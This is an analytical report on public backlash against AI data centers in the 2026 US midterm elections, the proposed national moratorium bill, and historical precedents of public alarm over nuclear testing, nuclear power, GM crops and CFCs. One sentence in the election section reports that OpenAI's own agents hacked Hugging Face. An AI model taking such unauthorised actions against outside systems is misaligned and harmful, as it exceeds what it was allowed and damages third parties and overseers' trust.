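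Early involvement by safety groups seems most likely to work on people who have a grievance but no settled demand. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026) describes Jack Gardner, a musician in Boise who was upset that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. He and his wife started a local branch of PauseAI, which has collected 500 signatures to slow AI. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas, became concerned after an AI companion damaged a friend's marriage. He invited a speaker from an AI education group and now warns other churches about AI, though he asks only for "common-sense regulation." Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Indiana, knew what they wanted from the start, because a company planned to build a data center 300 yards from their home. They sued and funded a campaign against the officials who had approved it. A safety group could have offered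 them little except help with that fight.

Safety advocates would also need to keep some influence after the first meeting. They helped to start Humans First, but it still took up other causes. Allies may stay closer to the original aim if they adopt it as their own. In Pittsburgh, a new coalition brings together student safety advocates and two unions with about 1,000 members each. One of its aims is a treaty between two countries, presumably the United States and China. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, which describes the coalition, admits that safety people are generally bad at building movements and suggests that experienced activists train them. The coalition is too new to show whether the unions would still push for a treaty if an employer offered them protection from layoffs instead.

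How much strategists need to steer the movement depends on what would reduce the danger. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* says some people worried about extinction would welcome the delay from a data center moratorium even without its other provisions. They need to steer the movement only slightly, if at all. Anyone who thinks only a verified international pause would help has to persuade a coalition to hold out for chip tracking and foreign inspections after its members have won what they joined for.

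## What the data center backlash achieved in the 2026 US elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the largest political test so far of public hostility to AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against data centers. In ten states, people also voted directly on whether to restrict data centers where they lived.

### The local ballot measures

The industry lost all but one of these local votes, although reports give different totals. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, counted 41 measures on 3 November, 40 of which went against the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* gives 44 out of 45, which matches the count from another tracker, Data Centers on the Ballot, that presumably defined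 a data center measure differently. A third count, 46 out of 47, covers the whole year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia found at least 50 measures on ballots during 2026, of which 47 had results by 4 November.

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, is the exception in every count. Its voters voted against requiring public hearings before officials approve large industrial projects.

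Across all the midterm ballot measures on data centers, 77% of voters rejected development, and citizens rather than officials had proposed more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Ohio held about half of the votes. In Urbana and Hubbard, 76% and 77% of voters chose to ban data centers outright, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure bans for ten years any facility that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

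Many of the other measures are milder. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes limits that apply only above 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or only for 180 days. But a 25-megawatt limit would still keep out a large AI facility. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). That is roughly 120 megawatts at average American household consumption. State law often protects approved projects from later restrictions.

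### Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Michigan

The most important result for the industry was in Texas, where the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott. She had called for a temporary ban on data center construction until the legislature passes rules on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott had once said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development." During the campaign he announced that the state would stop issuing permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

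In Ohio, former senator Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. Georgia elected Keisha Lance Bottoms, who wants to pause data center construction across the state. Democrats there also won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, supports both local limits on data centers and a pause on AI development.

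Republicans gained little from changing sides. Abbott lost, as did Ken Paxton in Texas and Mike Rogers in Michigan, the two Senate candidates who had broken with Trump over AI. Voters may have distrusted such late changes of position, or they may have cared more about party than about data centers. Despite anger at technology billionaires, a California proposal for a 5% wealth tax on billionaires appeared to be heading for defeat the morning after the election, according to *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026).

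### How much AI mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for the widely quoted total of 56%. However, the Center for AI Safety points out that more people cited government corruption, the cost of living, the war in Iran and immigration enforcement. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and wants Congress to slow the AI race, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans.

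The 56% figure doesn't show that AI decided the result. Voters could call several things crucial, and would often have chosen the same candidate without one of them. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the answers don't distinguish voters who fear superintelligence from those who fear higher electricity bills. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway.

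CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes the best evidence that the issue helped Democrats, an August survey of 1,000 adults. People who opposed data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Some of them may have turned against data centers because Democratic politicians did, so the survey can't show whether their opposition to data centers or their support for Democrats came first.

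A small number of voters switching over data centers can decide a close race. Brown beat Husted in Ohio by about five points, so 2.5% of voters switching from Husted to Brown over data centers would account for the whole margin. But FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against drawing a direct connection.

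### The money on each side

Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of political committees, spent at least $54 million, and Public First, a network that favours stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million by its own account (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026)). Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's advocacy arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The contest was therefore partly between AI companies, and the side that wanted more regulation had more money. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on Politico, gives lower totals of $44.4 million for supporters of regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's allies. Those figures may cover only direct spending on races.

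Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and had little record on AI, and its riskier choices mostly failed. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In Montana, it backed the Republican Aaron Flint, who also lost, while Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stricter rules, spent money against him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

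Both networks concentrated on the primaries, where they spent $50.7 million, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarizes. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, so the November results provide little evidence about whether AI money can defeat public anger.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a June primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and supports a data center moratorium. Nathan Calvin of the youth group Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within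 a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Public First's spending makes it hard to know how much the attacks helped him.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to make the moratorium national. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building new AI data centers and upgrading existing ones. It covers any facility that develops or runs AI models "at scale," as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware often needs.

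The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would need local consent and union labour. Congress could argue about these conditions for years, and the one on displacing workers may be impossible to meet in full.

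Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists no progress beyond referral to committees. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium when it appeared. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he would not "help hand the lead in AI to China." The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, predicted that a moratorium would slow online services, destroy hundreds of thousands of jobs and raise costs for families.

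For a safety strategist, the more serious criticism is that the bill is poorly designed to pause AI development. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents it as such a pause, for the safety of humanity, and the bill's opening section cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out. But the bill does not limit what companies may train in the data centers they already have. The approval process that would have to replace the moratorium covers products before release, so a company might avoid it by using its most capable system only in-house.

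The bill is better designed than local measures to limit computing power. Unlike those measures, it bans both upgrades and exports of AI hardware, so companies could not get around it by putting newer chips into old buildings and would find it harder to move abroad.

### Whether fewer data centers would slow frontier AI

AI companies want data centers partly because using more computing power is one of the main ways to make a model more capable. A shortage of data centers should therefore slow the companies down, unless they can build elsewhere or manage with less computing power.

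The Center for AI Safety expects AI companies to respond to limits on data centers by building elsewhere and by improving their models without extra computing power. If some states block construction, companies will build in others, and a national ban would give them strong economic reasons to build abroad. The center thinks AI systems could pose a catastrophic risk before a shortage of data centers slows progress.

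Moving to another state may be harder than that suggests, because the states that turned against the industry are the ones where it planned to build most. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Texas has 41% of the new American capacity due in 2028, Curi reports. Ohio, Georgia and Arizona come next, and Democrats won there too. Nearly two-thirds of the capacity due in 2028 could face delays. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the new governors of Ohio and Georgia have yet to settle the details and most analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently. Another firm, GLJ Research, estimates that Texas has only about a quarter of the capacity due by 2030.

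Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas. If he follows through, he would close off moving abroad as a way around limits on AI, even though he opposes such limits.

The effect is weaker still because most American data centers due in 2027 are already under construction, so delays would mainly affect 2028 and later. Newton writes that most industry leaders think hugely powerful systems may arrive within two years, and Wiblin points to evidence that AI could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If AI advances that quickly, the delays would come too late to matter much. If progress is slower, a year's delay in construction could give governments extra time.

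More efficient training would offset part of any delay. The lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* is that developers need a third as much computing each year as the year before to get the same result. At that rate, if the backlash kept a company's computing power flat for a year, the company could end the year able to train a model that would have needed three times as much computing at the start. Its progress would continue, but more slowly than with new data centers. A shortage might also slow the discovery of more efficient methods, because that research needs computing power too.

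AI companies use data centers both to train models and to run them for customers, so a company short of capacity could raise prices or limit customers' use before cutting back on training.

Higher costs would hurt smaller developers that rent data centers more than companies that already own large ones. National Law Review expects data centers that are already running or fully approved to become more valuable and charge higher rents. It also advises lenders to check whether their loans allow for new local restrictions. Free Press Journal reports that the election alarmed investors, but neither article estimates how much more financing will cost. Since the largest companies do most of the frontier work, higher costs could reduce competition while leaving frontier development largely unchanged.

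### Fear of voters or anger at buildings

For advocates of mobilization, politicians' behavior was the encouraging part of the election. Democrats ran no advertisements mentioning data centers between 2020 and 2024, but ran 659 in this election cycle, according to ynet. Abbott and Paxton changed their positions before voting began, which suggests that they feared the issue whether or not it later decided their races. Bores told Politico that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry is "just kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). In a victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told supporters that the "titans of Silicon Valley" were digging bunkers while warning that AI might end humanity.

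Critics can reply that politicians have learned to fear voters on data centers, which are a separate issue from AI training. In the August survey, people explained in their own words why they opposed a data center nearby. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. A governor could satisfy most of these people by making data centers pay for their own power and use less water. National Law Review already suggests to developers that projects may be well placed if they pay for their own infrastructure or generate power on site.

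Hostility to data centers is connected to hostility to AI itself. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose nearby data centers, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told The Intercept that the vote gave people a tangible way to fight back against the industry (Mansoor 2026, *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*). Voters had no ballot measure on larger training runs, so the results cannot show how they would have voted on one.

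The election therefore supports the claim that public hostility can change what politicians say, and sometimes what they do, about AI. It is much weaker evidence that this hostility will spread to frontier development without further work. The Center for AI Safety notes that the new officials who favour stronger measures, such as a pause, tend to come from the progressive wing, and that wider support is uncertain. Wiblin thinks that two events unrelated to data centers did most to build support in Congress for action on AI: Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and the hacking by OpenAI's own agents of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

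### Since the election

On 17 November, several House Democrats called for the national moratorium outside the Capitol, at an event hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) names Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, among the speakers, along with two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. The speakers complained mostly about energy, pollution and Trump's handling of AI. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

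Trump could veto it in any case. Overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin therefore expects more from measures that already appeal to both parties, such as protecting models from Chinese theft, and from hearings where company staff must answer under oath. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer is more hopeful. Newton reports that Hashim predicts a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

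More action is likely in the states. Hinojosa wants her moratorium to last until Texas legislators act, and their session ends in mid-2027. Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause on construction. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists further local votes on data centers scheduled for December in Arkansas and North Dakota.

The industry-backed group Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, although one of its main donors, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had backed out in September of giving its network another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Curi reports that many technology executives still intend to go ahead with the AI buildout but are looking for a way to make it more acceptable to the public.

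## How earlier technologies were regulated under public alarm

The votes on data centers are too recent to show whether public hostility makes a technology safer. Earlier alarms about nuclear tests, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and spray cans began decades ago, so their effects are easier to judge. All four led governments to act, but the action did not always reduce the danger people feared, and for nuclear power it may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

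### Nuclear testing

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. The fallout contaminated islanders, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. According to the United Nations, international concern about fallout escalated in those years.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first tried stopping nuclear tests voluntarily, without a treaty, from November 1958 to September 1961. The busiest period of testing in history followed. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last months of 1961 and 79 in 1962, nearly all of them in the atmosphere, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997).

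In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. Adding up the Acronym Institute's figures for the three countries gives these totals:

| Tests by the US, USSR and Britain | Up to the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere or under water | 457 | 0 |
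| Underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| All tests | 593 | 1,199 |

The treaty worked very well against fallout. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* reports that people's radiation exposure worldwide began to approach natural levels. France and China did not sign and conducted another 69 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Even North Korea has tested only underground.

People who feared nuclear war got much less from the treaty. The three countries averaged about 31 tests a year before it and 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, although no later year came close to the total for 1962. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* says most tests were done to develop weapons or study their effects, and that many underground explosions still leaked radioactive material. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996. It has not entered into force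 because it still needs ratification by nine states, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Public disagreement among scientists may be one reason the campaign didn't achieve more. A reader of Leicht's newsletter quoted a historian who found that scientists had to accept nuclear deterrence to influence policy. Their expertise then proved a weakness, because equally qualified scientists questioned whether a ban was feasible or worthwhile.

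The public was frightened by a side effect of the arms race, and the test ban was closely matched to that fear. AI companies could respond similarly to anger about data centers by using less water and paying for their own electricity while training larger models in them.

### Nuclear power

The three accidents that did most to make people afraid of nuclear power were the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion and fire at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan after the 2011 tsunami.

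The fullest estimate of how Chernobyl affected reactor construction is in Makarin, Qian and Wang's *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), a preliminary paper covering the 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. The number of working reactors rose quickly until 1985 and then grew much more slowly. The average democracy in the study added about one reactor a year before Chernobyl, fewer than one every two years afterwards, and eventually almost none. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes the economists' estimate that the accident left the world with 389 fewer plants.

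That number is probably too high. The economists count reactors when they start working, and reactors take many years to approve and build, so most of those missing in the late 1980s must reflect decisions companies made before Chernobyl. For the same reason, the continued rise in American reactors after 1979 does not show that Three Mile Island had no effect, since companies had ordered most of those reactors earlier. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* agrees that fear contributed to the drop in construction but points out that demand for electricity in rich countries began growing much more slowly around the same time. A forecast that extends the boom of the early 1980s does not account for that slowdown.

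Nuclear power best illustrates the friction that some advocates of mobilization hope to create for AI. The United States never banned reactors, but opponents could protest between a plant's approval and its completion, and regulators often added requirements during construction. Approval alone takes six to seven years. Companies have abandoned 40 unfinished American reactors since the 1980s, and the expected cost of two in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion.

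Competitors of nuclear power also used the alarm. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, especially when votes were close. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the concern that people with other interests will steer public alarm.

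Fewer reactors mean fewer chances of a meltdown, but the economists say they cannot reliably estimate that benefit. They also found that countries kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that older reactors have more accidents. Public fear may therefore have made the remaining nuclear industry more dangerous.

Burning other fuels in place of the unbuilt reactors did more harm. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the resulting air pollution has caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide since 1986, though they warn against taking the figure literally. The estimate also depends on a doubtful forecast of how many reactors countries would otherwise have built.

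The estimates for Fukushima are more reliable, because Japan and Germany shut down reactors that already existed. All of Japan's reactors had stopped by May 2012, and only two ran again before August 2015. Fossil fuels' share of electricity generation rose from 62% to 88%, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, compared regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity in winter and more of them died in cold weather. They estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, or more than 4,500 if the effect was the same in the rest of Japan.

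One projection puts the eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation at 130. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a Cato Institute summary by Neidell and colleagues of an earlier version of their study, adds 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation. The total of 1,362 slightly exceeds the deaths they attributed to the shutdown in the 21 cities, so their claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on extending the result to the whole country. They also do not count any deaths that the shutdown may have prevented by averting other accidents.

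Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) found that the country mostly replaced it with coal power and imported electricity, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of the cost came from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version of the study put these at about 1,100 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The policy still remained popular, with 81% of Germans supporting it in a 2015 survey cited in emLab's *Out of phase*. Coal smoke harms people gradually and without a single dramatic event, so voters had little reason to notice the harm.

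Critics of mobilization can use this history to argue that alarm makes people overlook the harm done by whatever replaces the thing they fear. Advocates can reasonably reply that the worst nuclear accident is limited in scale, while the worst AI accident might kill everyone. Someone who puts a substantial probability on that outcome could accept large losses, such as medicines that arrive years late, to avoid it. The nuclear comparison is more persuasive to people who already think fears of AI are exaggerated.

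### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) crops without any accident involving them. *Go Mobilize*, an essay that draws lessons for AI campaigners, links the change to the mad cow disease crisis, the arrival of GM crops in 1996 and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997. It notes that these events had no logical connection to the safety of GM food. Newspaper coverage of GM crops increased and became more negative, much as the theory of availability cascades would predict. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

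Protests against GM food were small. Some activists dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's headquarters, and the essay found no demonstration of tens of thousands of people in those years. But campaigners got all the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients by the spring of 1999, and Green parties were in government in several countries. National governments could also act alone, and many banned crops that the EU had approved.

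That patchwork of national rules led companies to support a common European standard, and the strictest countries then used their votes to block a weak one. American states' AI laws now form a similar patchwork, and AI companies are also asking for a single standard. But unlike those European governments, American states have no vote in Congress, which can preempt their laws.

The EU approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, agreed to suspend approvals until the EU had stricter rules, though no law imposed this moratorium. It ended on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission approved a pest-resistant sweet corn for use as food, as Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends*.

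The moratorium covered sales but also affected research, because companies must run field trials of a GM crop before they can apply to sell it. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) found that notifications of these trials in the EU fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reported that about 22% of respondents to a European Commission survey gave legal uncertainty as the main reason for cancelling GM research. Fear of vandalism also discouraged trials. This precedent is encouraging for advocates of mobilization because companies cut back development once they expected to have no market.

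However, researchers elsewhere carried on, and field trials increased in the United States and in many countries in Asia, Africa and South America. In 2002 farmers grew GM crops on 58.7 million hectares worldwide, but in the EU only on small areas such as 25,000 hectares of maize in Spain. Even after the moratorium ended, European farmers were still growing less than 0.1 million hectares a year by 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. A technology can evidently stay rare in one region for decades and still spread through the rest of the world. Keeping AI rare in one region would therefore be of little use against a system that could cause a catastrophe from anywhere.

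It is hard to say what danger the moratorium on GM crops reduced. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, scientists generally agreed at the time that the crops posed no risk to food safety or the environment. The protests therefore show that public alarm can stop a profitable technology even when most scientists see no danger.

*Go Mobilize* gives further reasons for caution in applying the GM food case to AI. GM food offered shoppers little besides slightly lower prices, whereas half of Americans say AI is good for them personally. Governments also did not see GM food as a race they had to win, while the US government treats AI as a contest with China.

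### Ozone and spray cans

In the early 1970s many spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In November 1974, soon after scientists warned of the danger, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the US government to ban these sprays immediately. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) cites a Harvard study that predicted the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years if people kept using CFCs at the same rate.

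Manufacturers and shoppers began giving up CFC sprays before any federal ban. The household products company SC Johnson removed CFCs from its production lines in June 1975. By its own account, an executive elsewhere in the industry had urged it to wait for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion." CFC emissions from spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Those totals do not separate the effect of people avoiding sprays from the effect of companies changing the gas because they expected a ban.

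Meanwhile, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, spent a year studying whether CFCs deplete ozone and confirmed that they do, as Time's *Ozone Alert* reported. In 1978 three federal agencies banned "non-essential" uses of CFCs in sprays. Singer (2023), in *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*, notes that the agencies exempted some medical inhalers and products for maintaining aircraft. The rule therefore addressed most of the harm from spray cans while sparing the uses that were hardest to replace.

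But CFCs were also coolants, and the American rule did not restrict that use. An international agreement came only after scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985. Governments opened the Montreal Protocol for signature in 1987, it took effect in 1989, and every country eventually joined. According to EarthSky, countries have since revised it eight times. The chemist Mario Molina, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on CFCs, said in National Geographic's *Healing the Ozone Layer* (2013) that the treaty was working. The ozone layer may recover by the middle of this century.

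Ozone is the best case for combining public alarm with a precise rule, but the public deserves more credit for the spray can ban than for the treaty. The treaty came more than a decade after the first alarm, and it was scientists who made the discovery that made an agreement urgent. The case still gives advocates of mobilization a response to Leicht, who fears that a movement cannot change its demands as quickly as AI changes. After 1987, officials and scientists could revise the ozone limits without asking a mass movement to agree to each change.

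### Conditions that separate the outcomes

The Montreal Protocol turned out much better than the retreat from nuclear power. Five conditions might explain why: visible harm, safe substitutes, a small number of producers, scientific agreement and limits that others can verify.

A visible disaster helps to alarm people, but it does not make the resulting policy good, and restrictions can come without one. Chernobyl was about as visible as an industrial disaster can be, and the policies that followed probably did a lot of damage. GM crops had harmed nobody visibly when Europe stopped approving them. AI already has visible victims, such as teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots, but legislators cannot learn from those deaths how to prevent a loss of human control.

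What people use instead seems to matter most. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other gases or hand pumps, and most shoppers never noticed. Japan and Germany replaced nuclear power partly with coal and other fossil fuels, which kill people through air pollution. Governments that tested nuclear weapons moved their tests underground, which reduced fallout and let them continue the arms race.

*Go Mobilize* argues that consumers would lose little from a pause, because they could keep the AI systems they already have. This is a fair point about consumers, but companies and governments want the next system. If one country pauses, they might instead use a system that a less careful developer builds elsewhere.

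Most atmospheric nuclear testing ended once three governments agreed to stop, and a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. A few companies similarly do most frontier AI work, which should make it easier to regulate. This advantage will shrink if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

By the time governments negotiated over CFCs, scientists largely agreed on what the gases did. AI researchers still disagree about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and companies can always quote those who think it is negligible. A reader commenting on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on earlier protests against technology, wrote that policymakers see AI as something like the railroads, and that they would see it as something like CFCs only if there were a clear scientific consensus on the existential threat.

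Limits on AI are also hard to verify. Radioactive material in the air reveals a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and in 1986 Swedish monitors detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Inspectors can find a data center in satellite images but cannot tell from them whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Chip tracking and inspections might solve this, but no international system for either exists yet.

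Frontier AI therefore clearly meets only one of the five conditions. The test ban still offers some hope, because it shows that rivals in an arms race can make an agreement and keep it for decades. But the United States and the Soviet Union gave up only a way of testing that they could do without, and they kept developing weapons. A pause on frontier AI would require the United States and China to stop developing it.

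### How the choice of cases affects the answer

A critic of public alarm who cites nuclear power, or an advocate who cites the ozone layer, can describe the case accurately and still mislead. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has claimed that technologies spread by default, and *Efficacy of AI Activism* responds by examining six cases of protest. A few examples of restraint are enough to show that spread is not inevitable, but finding out how often protest works would also require studying protests that achieved nothing.

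The choice of nuclear testing, nuclear power, GM crops and CFCs as cases has the same bias, since alarm about each led to some kind of policy. Anger at social media companies led to four years of hearings in Congress but almost no federal law, and including cases like that would make alarm look less effective. *Go Mobilize* chose GM crops because powerful companies promoted them and because, like AI at the time, they had caused no obvious disaster. These are good reasons, but GM crops are also a case in which the protesters won. *Go Mobilize*, whose author discloses having taken part in AI protests, still concludes that a pause would be hard to win in the short run, mainly because AI protesters lacked political allies.

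Four cases are also too few to test five conditions, because almost any explanation can be made to fit them. Whether a case counts as a success depends on the goal. Someone who wanted to end fallout would call the 1963 treaty a triumph, but an opponent of the arms race could say that it removed the public's main reason to care.

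## How public alarm could speed AI up

Some critics of mobilization worry that public alarm about AI could bring powerful systems sooner. Fear of nuclear power led Japan and Germany to burn more coal, but it did not have the equivalent effect of leading anyone to build more reactors. Warnings about AI might attract people who want to build powerful systems, or provoke the industry into organizing against regulation. They might also turn possible partners into enemies, or push companies to finish risky work before a law forbids it. Any of these responses counts against mobilization only if the alarm causes it and it makes frontier development faster than it would otherwise have been.

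### Warnings as advertising

Long before they had a public audience, safety researchers feared that political attention would start a race to superintelligence, and Transformer recounts that they kept their work quiet partly for that reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of the technology's dangers, but according to Transformer it also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. If so, a warning about superintelligence helped create one of the companies most likely to build it. Daniel Filan, a researcher surveyed about the safety field's mistakes, compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

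Transformer makes the claim about Bostrom's book in passing and doesn't quote a founder. The claim is plausible because some of OpenAI's founders seem to have been in the audience for such warnings. *A guide to the AI tribes* (Justen) relays a report that Greg Brockman organized a reading group for LessWrong, a forum whose members took AGI seriously when few others did, before he co-founded OpenAI, but this doesn't show why he started the company.

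Even if the book mattered, it did not begin the pursuit of AGI. DeepMind had been working on AGI since 2010, and Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, months before the book came out. But without OpenAI, Google might have faced less competition and moved more slowly, so the book could have led to powerful systems some years earlier.

The 2014 book in this precedent also impressed a few founders who had money and technical skill. Office workers who fear for their jobs won't start AI laboratories, and by 2026 investors already knew that AI might be powerful. Broad public hostility should therefore advertise AI much less than the book did.

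A politician may hear a warning about a dangerous technology as a reason to own it. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) argues that Trump's government sees AI as like a large, dangerous dog that only a masculine owner can control. Trump called the warnings a hoax, but he also told his followers that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. But he had wanted to beat China in AI well before the warnings of September 2026, so they can at most have strengthened his interest.

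Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that AI companies feed public fear because they profit from it. In the usual account of a moral panic, the media and the authorities exaggerate the threat from a group on the margins of society. With AI, many of the warnings come from the heads of the leading companies, about their own products. Saying that a product could destroy civilization implies that it is immensely powerful, and therefore valuable. The claim also helps the companies seek subsidized energy and looser environmental rules, so that they can build the product before China does. Protesters who talk about "AI" as a single force with a will of its own unintentionally repeat the companies' message.

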